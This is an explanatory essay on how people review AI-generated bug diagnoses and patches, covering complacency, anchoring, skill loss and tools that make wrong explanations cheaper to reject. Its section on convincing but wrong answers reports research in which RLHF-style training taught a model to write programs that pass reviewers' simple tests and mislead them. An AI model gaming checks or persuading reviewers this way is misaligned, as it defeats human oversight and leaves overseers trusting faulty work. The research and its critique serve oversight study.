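Reviewing pull requests between other jobs is more like using the simulator with several tasks than the one with only gauges. But an AI's accuracy varies a great deal from one kind of bug to another, which might keep people alert, as the changing system did. They would have to notice the errors, though, because otherwise the AI would seem consistently reliable. Zhang and colleagues' students mostly did not notice them.

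Anyone who looks at the gauge at the right moment can see the fault, but an engineer can look at the lock explanation for a long time without seeing what is wrong with it. So more attention would probably help less with near misses than it did in the simulator.

### Rare errors

People also miss rare things even when searching for them is their only task. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they say they have found something.

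Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 30% of breast cancers when the test cases were mixed into their normal screening work, where few cases have cancer. They missed 12% when half of the cases had cancer. Some of the misses in laboratory studies may have come from people pressing the wrong key, though. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer.

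Suppose reviewers missed wrong AI explanations at the same rates as the volunteers missed tools:

| Explanations that are wrong | Wrong ones that people miss | Undetected errors per 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People become about four times as likely to miss an error, but there are 50 times fewer errors to miss, so undetected errors still fall by more than 90%.

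The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment recognised only 24% of the wrong patches, even though nearly half of the patches they judged were wrong. Neither the rarity of wrong patches nor a long run of good ones can explain the misses. Such reviewers already miss so many errors that rarer errors could not make them much worse. If half of 1,000 explanations are wrong and reviewers miss 76% of the wrong ones, they miss 380 errors, compared with 10 if only 1% are wrong and they miss every one.

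So worse checking can cancel out a large improvement in accuracy only in combination with other changes. At the rates in the table, a team that used the better AI for 12 times as many bugs would have as many undetected errors as before. The team might also stop writing tests or monitoring releases because the AI is so rarely wrong, and then each undetected error would last longer and do more damage.

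### Looking where the AI review points

People can be anchored without spending less time. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the programs, including duplicated code, misleading comments and logical errors. The developers had an average of 11 years' programming experience and submitted 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, they started from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that review but told participants it was automatic.

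ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. One problem ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. Developers who started from the reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. If they had found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%. That estimate is probably too high, because ChatGPT may have found the easy problems and left the hard ones. Still, the developers found few planted problems beyond those in the reviews.

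The developers' final reviews contained 11.8 issues on average, of which 7.1 came from ChatGPT and 4.7 from the developers themselves. Developers without help found 7.7 on average. Two outside programmers rated ChatGPT's additional issues less serious than the planted ones, with scores of 1.6 and 2.2 on a three-point scale.

Each reviewer commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it, but with it, different reviewers more often commented on the same lines. Together, the reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines, while those that started from ChatGPT's covered 371. In one program, three reviewers working without help found eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review found three such issues.

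This overlap matters when a team relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed. Two reviewers who each find half of the problems would together miss a quarter if they searched independently. They could miss half if both searched only where the AI commented, in which case the second review would add nothing. In the case of the duplicate orders, two people who read an explanation about a race in the server would both examine the server, and might never open the app's code.

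Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help, 56 with ChatGPT's review and 57 with the complete review. The differences were not statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues discarded 13 of the 72 recorded times because of measurement errors. The automatic reviews showed no sign of saving time, even when they were entirely correct, since the developers still had to read each comment and compare it with the code. The developers' confidence was about the same in every condition. Someone who measured only time or confidence would not have noticed that the developers were searching differently.

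The result is uncertain because there were only 24 reviews per condition. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. ChatGPT's reviews were more often incomplete than wrong, so this experiment is about omission errors and doesn't show how reviewers would have treated a confident account of a bug that wasn't there. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably have found more of the planted problems.

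The effect also occurs without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. They also cite Spadini and colleagues, who found that showing reviewers existing comments helped them notice certain bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Directing reviewers' attention helps if it leads them to the right place, but does harm otherwise.

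### Convincing but wrong answers

Developers often train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people can't tell a right answer from one that merely looks right, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to detect. For the programming part, they trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to solve competition-style problems. People in a pilot had usually checked such programs with two or three simple tests, so instead of using human ratings in training, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

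Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs from before and after this training. They had up to ten minutes per program, could run the code and write their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments. Their approval rate was 14 percentage points higher for the later programs, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems.

| Students' judgments | Before training | After training |
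|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments overall | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs they approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 9.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training. They wrote slightly more tests and spent slightly longer, so they didn't put in less effort, though the ten-minute limit left little room for a larger increase.

The programs from after the training were harder to read, with more complicated conditions and fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on running them. Wrong programs from before the training usually failed the first test a student wrote, but some wrong programs from after it passed every test the students wrote. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests. An earlier program for the same problem passed 58% but failed a student's first test.

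These students were judging code, not fluent explanations, and they approved wrong programs because the programs passed the checks that people tend to run. This resembles the problem of plausible patches, and a coding agent trained to make a project's tests pass could learn to write similar programs. The lock comes with a test that sends two simultaneous requests, and a reviewer who thinks to run it will see it pass.

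Wen and colleagues tested persuasion by argument in a separate experiment, using questions about long stories. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training the model raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65% in one training setup and from 47% to 70% in another. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

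Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in that part of the work (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training software had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model that scored the arguments was not given the stories, so training could reward an argument only for how it sounded. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw it gain higher scores at the expense of accuracy.

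The programming part had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the training for programming or either experiment with people.

The students' mistakes are real, whatever made the programs the way they were. The two sets of programs were correct about equally often, but people missed many more errors in one set. So a model's errors can be made harder to catch without making the model more accurate. The experiment is much weaker evidence that normal training does this. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback.

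The closest evidence on bug explanations is an experiment by Jahan and colleagues, in which diagnoses that named the wrong cause raised both participants' confidence and the share of their repairs that were correct. To isolate the explanation's persuasive effect, researchers could give two groups the same wrong patch, with a fluent explanation for only one group, and compare how many in each group accept it.

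### Whether debugging less makes people worse at checking

Even programmers who intend to check an AI's explanation carefully need to know how to debug. People learn this largely by getting stuck on their own errors, which happens much less often when they use AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had 35 minutes to write two small programs using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI, which they had known about in advance.

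Participants with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. A random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70% of the time. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to look for this result.

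Participants without AI ran into more errors, including misunderstandings of the ideas the quiz covered, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is why these participants learned more.

Results also seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Seven participants asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as high as the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four participants who repeatedly asked the AI to find or check their errors averaged 24% and took 31 minutes, the lowest score and slowest time of any group. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the four may have been struggling from the start.

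A quiz about one unfamiliar library, taken minutes later, measures what people had just learned. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It is more relevant to engineers reviewing an agent's fix in a part of the system they have never worked on, which they would once have learned by debugging it.

Some evidence also suggests that AI use and skill can grow together. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and compares their practice with the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI. The study infers AI use when people's practice records show more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure. Its results fit the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice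 and exclude those who use it instead of practising. The signs of AI use are indirect, since a programmer who is improving without AI will also need fewer retries.

If debugging skill does decline, people may not see it as a reason to use AI less. In the cost model, a less practised programmer takes longer to diagnose a bug unaided. With the example times and perfect checking, a 50% increase in that time lowers the break-even accuracy from 42% to 29%. The AI then looks more useful, but only because the programmer has become slower without it. The same programmer would probably also take longer to check each explanation and miss more of the wrong ones.

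Teachers could try to preserve the skill by giving students AI code that contains errors. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, with 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in words, and GPT-4o mini wrote it in C. The system showed students incorrect programs unchanged, but it usually had the same model add a small bug to correct ones first, such as counting each negative number twice. For about one correct program in seven, the system failed to produce a suitable bug and showed the correct code. In all other cases, students had to edit the code themselves to finish.

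Students' next attempts succeeded 90% of the time when the first buggy program contained a planted bug, compared with 51% when the bug was the AI's own. Students edited the code straight away in 68% of cases with planted bugs and 45% of cases with the AI's own bugs. Although the median repair of a planted bug changed four characters, students responded to a planted bug by prompting the AI again in almost a third of cases.

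The gap between 90% and 51% doesn't mean that people are good at handling near misses, because the system planted bugs only in programs that had been correct. The student had already described the task well enough, and only a small repair remained. Students also saw failing tests for every bug, and the course had warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes. They practised repairing code they knew was wrong, whereas someone checking the lock explanation sees passing tests and first has to suspect an error.

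Many students wrote that the exercise had helped them understand and debug code, and about half found the bugs easy to locate and fix. The study by Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group and no test afterwards, so it is unknown whether the students became better at checking.

### When checking less is reasonable

Missed errors don't prove that someone was complacent. Moray and Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that a person who checks an instrument exactly as often as its failure rate justifies will still miss some failures, because they have to look elsewhere in between. To demonstrate complacency, researchers must work out how much checking would have been right and then show that people did less.

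In the cost model, checking an AI that is right 99% of the time is worthwhile only if an undetected error wastes more than about 15½ hours. If reviewers missed 30% of errors instead of 20% because errors had become rare, that threshold would rise to about 18 hours. Reviewers whose attention has slipped therefore have slightly less reason to check, and if they stopped checking, they would get even less practice.

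Engineers may also be less complacent than the laboratory results suggest. In the company records Chen and Stratton studied, reviews became slower and drew more comments after coding agents arrived. One person Newman and colleagues interviewed felt that every pull request now needed close scrutiny.

However, these engineers had good reason to be suspicious, since many were seeing more oversized and poorly understood changes than before. Complacency should appear later, after agents have done good work for a long time. Researchers could use the same records to test whether individual reviewers spend less time per changed line on bug fixes as agents improve. But the records would show only how long people looked. The reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study and the students in Wen and colleagues' study spent at least as much time as their comparison groups and still missed serious errors.

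A team can't tell whether it checks too little unless it knows how often its AI is wrong and what the missed errors cost.

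## Trials of ways to make wrong explanations cheaper to reject

Researchers have tried to help people reject wrong AI explanations faster, to keep more of these explanations from reaching people, and to make people less likely to accept them. Most of the trials used small groups, older models or tasks other than debugging, and few measured how long people took to reject a wrong explanation.

### Explanations that come with an experiment

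Alaboudi and LaToza's participants did well when hypotheses came with instructions for testing them. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, went further and had the AI system carry out the test. Their system, AutoSD, follows Zeller's method of scientific debugging. It gives ChatGPT a faulty function, a test that fails, the error message and, if there is one, the bug report. Then it proceeds as follows:

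1. The model writes a hypothesis about the cause and a prediction that should hold if the hypothesis is true.
2. It writes an experiment, which is either a debugger command that prints a value at a certain line, or a small edit to the code followed by another run of the failing test.
3. Ordinary software runs the experiment and returns the actual result.
4. The model compares the result with the prediction and marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided.
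5. After at most three rounds, or earlier if the model signals that it has finished, it writes a patch. A reviewer can open the record of each round.

When Kang and colleagues let the model invent the experiment's results instead of running it, the share of runs that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The "finished" signal also became misleading. Patches that followed it were 11 percentage points less likely to pass the tests, whereas with real results they were 12 points more likely to pass. AutoSD fixed about as many bugs as the same model did when asked directly for a patch, but could take about five times as long.

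Fourteen students and six professional developers then judged six patches each, three with AutoSD's record and three without. They took about as long with the record as without it. They judged more accurately with it on five of the six real bugs, including the two whose patches were wrong, but on only two of the six artificial bugs. Only about five people saw each patch with the record and five without, so one or two people could account for some of these differences. On one artificial bug, accuracy fell with the record because some participants accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

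Failed experiments could be informative too. For one of the wrong patches, AutoSD tried to pause the program at a line that the failing test never reached. It then attributed the failure to the test and wrote a patch that had little to do with any of its hypotheses. Participants rated this record as unhelpful, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, perhaps because they could see how little evidence supported the patch, which a fluent summary would probably have hidden.

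Only one of the six professionals was satisfied with the explanations. The professionals said they would have to verify the explanations rigorously, and that even then the explanations had limited value because they weren't connected to what the software was supposed to do.

Rival explanations also have to predict different results for an experiment to help choose between them. For the duplicate orders, a system like AutoSD might send two simultaneous requests, get two orders and mark the lock hypothesis as supported. The experiment would be real and its result correct, but it wouldn't show what the customers' phones had done.

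### Questions that discard several patches at once

*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2020) describes InPaFer, a tool that compares the program's behavior under many patches for the same bug to find where they differ. In one example from a mathematics library, two wrong patches made the failing test run a line that sets the result to zero, and the correct patch did not. If the programmer answers that the test shouldn't reach that line, InPaFer discards both wrong patches. The programmer can also be asked whether a variable's value is right or whether a particular function needs to change.

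Liang and colleagues first simulated a programmer who always answers InPaFer's questions correctly, using 8,654 patches for 85 bugs. Filtering took about three questions per bug. For 42 bugs, it removed every wrong patch and kept any correct ones. For 20 bugs, InPaFer produced no questions, mostly because the patches were too similar.

Thirty students then had half an hour for each of four bugs. Every number in this table except the totals is out of ten students.

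| Patches available for the bug | Fixed it unaided | Fixed it with the patches | Fixed it with patches and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, of which 3 correct | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 48, of which 1 correct | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 8, none correct but some partly right | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 24, none correct or useful | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total (out of 40) | 24 | 28 | 39 |

The most relevant bug here is the one with 24 useless patches. All the students working unaided fixed it, but only half of those given the patches did. With the questions, nine out of ten fixed it. Liang and colleagues conclude that low-quality patches no longer reduced performance significantly, although ten students per group is too few to rule out moderate harm. Across the four bugs, students with the questions took 25% less time on average than those working unaided.

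Filtering works only if the programmer answers correctly. Some students gave a wrong answer, lost the correct patches and had to start again. In the simulation, questions about variable values removed wrong patches fastest, but students seldom used them because they were hard to answer. The students preferred to say which function needed changing, which is risky if they already believe a wrong explanation. An engineer who believed the lock explanation would say that the server function needs changing and might discard the patch to the app. It is safer to ask whether the server had finished the first order when the second request arrived, because the engineer can look up the answer.

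### Checks inside the diagnostic agent

Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard to prevent wrong diagnoses, basing it on the failures they had catalogued. DiagGuard adds prompts and tools to an existing agent. Before the agent's first query, it provides an overview of the available data, so that the agent is less likely to overlook, say, the storage servers. It also gives the agent a checklist at the start and makes the agent compare its draft answer with the evidence at the end. DiagGuard has no access to the correct answer.

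Agents located the fault more often with DiagGuard in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark that Lu and colleagues tested, with gains of 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Twelve of the combinations used only 57 incidents each, so a gain of 3.5 points there means two more correct answers. The largest gain was for an agent that was right only 3.5% of the time without DiagGuard.

A test on 400 incidents, repeated five times, gives a more reliable estimate. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the cost of running the model rose from 9 to 16 cents per incident. Assuming the cost model's example times and perfect checking, the higher accuracy would increase the average time saved per incident from half a minute to 2.7 minutes.

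DiagGuard reduced skipped checks but not misunderstandings. On the 57 incidents, agents abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result in 5% of runs, down from 15%. They misunderstood a measurement in 14% of runs, compared with 12% before. Reviewers find misunderstandings harder to spot than skipped checks, so the remaining wrong diagnoses may take longer to reject, but Lu and colleagues did not test this with people.

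### Withholding doubtful answers

An AI system can also withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues at Google (2025) had a repair agent make 20 attempts to fix each of 174 human-reported bugs. Only 11% of the attempts passed a test the agent had not seen.

They then added two filters. Before any repair, a model estimated the chance of success from the bug report and skipped the bug if the estimate was below 50%. After the repair, another model scored each patch so that reviewers would see only the better ones.

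| What reviewers would see | Bugs remaining | Patches that work |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 174 | 11% |
| Patches for bugs that look fixable | 39 | 21% |
| Of these, patches the checking model accepts | 33 | 29% |
| Only patches that score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Only patches that score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

Without the filters, reviewers would reject almost eight patches for each one that works. If they took 10.3 minutes to judge each wrong patch, as Zhang and colleagues' students did, they would spend about 80 minutes on wrong patches for each working one. With the strictest filter, they would spend about nine minutes.

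The filters also hide good patches. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once, and the published rates imply that the filter on bug reports alone removed 30 of those 47. At the strictest setting, reviewers would see patches for at most 12.

The cost model can be used to choose the threshold. An explanation is worth showing only if its chance of being right exceeds the break-even accuracy. In the earlier example, this was 42% with perfect checking and 73% with careless checking. By this standard, only the strictest filter in the table makes the patches worth reviewing, and only for careful reviewers.

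Google had already dealt with a similar trade-off in static analysis, which uses software to look for likely bugs in code without running it. An engineer who worked on one such tool writes in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019) that Google typically requires a false-positive rate below 10%. Google counts a warning as an "effective" false positive if the developer takes no useful action on it, so even a warning about a real bug can count as one if the developer can't understand it.

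According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, developers can mark a warning as not useful, and the teams responsible remove or improve unhelpful checks. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that engineers choose to fix thousands of the detected issues every day. This shows that developers will act on many automatic warnings, but it doesn't show that 10% is the best limit.

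A 10% limit is far stricter than the cost model's 42% break-even accuracy, which would allow 58% of explanations to be wrong. One reason may be that nobody asked for these warnings. Many concern code that has not caused a failure yet, so a correct warning saves less time than a correct diagnosis of a bug that somebody is already fixing. Developers can also learn from false alarms to ignore later warnings. The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it treats each explanation separately. A coding agent that opens pull requests without being asked should probably meet a stricter limit than one that answers an engineer's question in chat.

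### A second AI as the checker

Cambronero and colleagues also measured how well the scoring model in Google's experiment, a second AI, checked the first one's patches. Among patches that had passed the ordinary build and test checks, it rejected 58% of those that didn't work and 24% of those that did. This raised the share of working patches from 19% to 30%, so a reviewer who took the model's approval as proof would still have been wrong 70% of the time.

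The checking model's method made a large difference. The model first wrote a description of a correct fix, based on the bug report and the original code, and then compared the patch with it. Another version skipped the description and read the full record of the repair agent's work. It rejected only 7% of the patches that didn't work, perhaps because the agent's account of its work was persuasive.

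Writing a separate description did not make the check fully independent. One bug report described a particular situation in which amounts should appear without decimals. The repair agent removed the decimals everywhere. The checking model also left the restriction out of its description, and it accepted the patch. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that checking helps less when the models are related.

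The checker also had access only to the source files that the agent had edited. In the case of the duplicate orders, it would have read the server's code but not the app's. A checker with this limit can detect a badly written patch but will have trouble detecting one that is in the wrong place.

Cambronero and colleagues also tried AI checking on 50 bugs that came with a test to reproduce the failure. Half of the patches that passed this test were correct, and the strictest AI check raised that to 62%. It did not help with the 17 data races, bugs in which parts of a program use the same data at the same time without coordination. The researchers suspect that the checker approved patches that added a lock, which removed the race but had drawbacks that Google's developers would not accept.

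### Thinking before seeing the answer

None of these filters removes every wrong explanation, so some researchers have tried to change how people read the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed data from 199 people who looked at photos of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked.

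When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer right away found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using one of the other designs (a difference of 0.66 standard deviations). The share who followed the wrong suggestion was 64% among people who saw the answer right away and 48% among those using the other design (0.36 standard deviations). People without AI did best on these questions, getting 49% right.

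Across all the questions, however, people did about equally well whether they saw the AI's answer immediately (56%) or not (57%). Those who didn't see it immediately probably made less use of its correct suggestions. They also rated the system as more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

An engineer who fully diagnosed every bug before asking the AI would save no time on diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions a quicker option from medicine and aviation, requiring people to give an alternative hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis.

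Suppose that naming an alternative takes two minutes per bug and reduces missed errors by a quarter, as the designs did in the meal experiment. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people would otherwise miss 76% of its errors, this step saves about 2.3 minutes per bug when a missed error wastes an hour, barely more than the time it takes. When a missed error wastes ten hours, it saves about 23 minutes. A team could reserve this step for bugs where a wrong fix would do serious damage.

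### Explanations that make errors visible

People may also be more willing to check if checking is easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to pick the correct exit from four in a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, or a written list of its steps, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

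In the largest mazes, people followed wrong suggestions less often when they could see the highlighted path. The estimated effect was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. If this is on the usual log-odds scale, the highlighting cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 80%. It had no clear effect in small and medium mazes, which took less effort to solve unaided. The written steps described the same path but didn't help in mazes of any size.

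Most AI explanations of bugs are more like the written steps. A reader has to match each sentence to the code and the logs, which may take nearly as long as diagnosing the bug. An answer that put the two arrival times next to the claim that the requests overlapped would be easier to check, more like a highlighted path that runs through a wall. The engineers at Westermo similarly valued the log entries in AI reports even when they rejected the conclusions.

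In one version of the maze, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. But the software had to detect the error to mark it, so it could have withheld the answer instead. With real bugs, an AI system can rarely mark its own mistake, though it can show the evidence that would reveal it.

People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correctly solved maze from one cent to 50 cents. A company that rewards reviewers only for approving pull requests quickly gives them an incentive to check less carefully.

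### A stopping rule for the duplicate orders

Even with better explanations, an engineer has to decide when to give up on one. The rule below follows from the cost model, but nobody has tested it.

Suppose that diagnosing the bug unaided would take S minutes and that the AI's explanation has a probability p of being right. Testing it saves up to S minutes if it is right. If it is wrong, the engineer loses the testing time plus a detour of d minutes. Testing therefore saves time on average only if it takes less than

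T = pS − (1 − p)d.

For the duplicate orders, let S be two hours and d 15 minutes. Failures that occur only a few times a week are hard to diagnose, so a reasonable value for p is 30%, close to the best model's score on the hard TrainTicket faults. The limit is then 36 − 10.5 minutes, or about 25 minutes. The engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Name a rival explanation (the automatic repeat) and an observation that separates it from the AI's (the time between the two requests).
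2. Choose a test that fits within the limit. Reading the log takes five minutes. Simulating double taps takes an hour and would not separate the two explanations.
3. Act on the result. The log shows that the requests never overlapped, so the engineer drops the lock explanation. The remaining 20 minutes can go towards testing the automatic repeat, for example by blocking a reply in the test copy.
4. If the 25 minutes run out without a clear result, perhaps because the server doesn't record arrival times, return to unaided diagnosis. Starting with a component that the AI didn't mention, such as the app, may reduce anchoring.

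The 25-minute limit applies to all of the AI's explanations of the bug together. If the engineer got another 25 minutes for each new explanation, they could end up in the kind of loop Huang and colleagues observed, where programmers kept trying wrong hypotheses even though a prover rejected each fix.

The result depends heavily on p. In the earlier example, the AI gave the double tap a probability of 60%. Using that as p would raise the limit to 66 minutes, enough time for the misleading simulation. The AI's past accuracy on similar bugs is a better basis for p, but few teams are likely to have recorded it. The formula also assumes that a right explanation saves all of the diagnosis time. The engineer would still have to read the code and confirm the fix, so the actual limit should be somewhat shorter.
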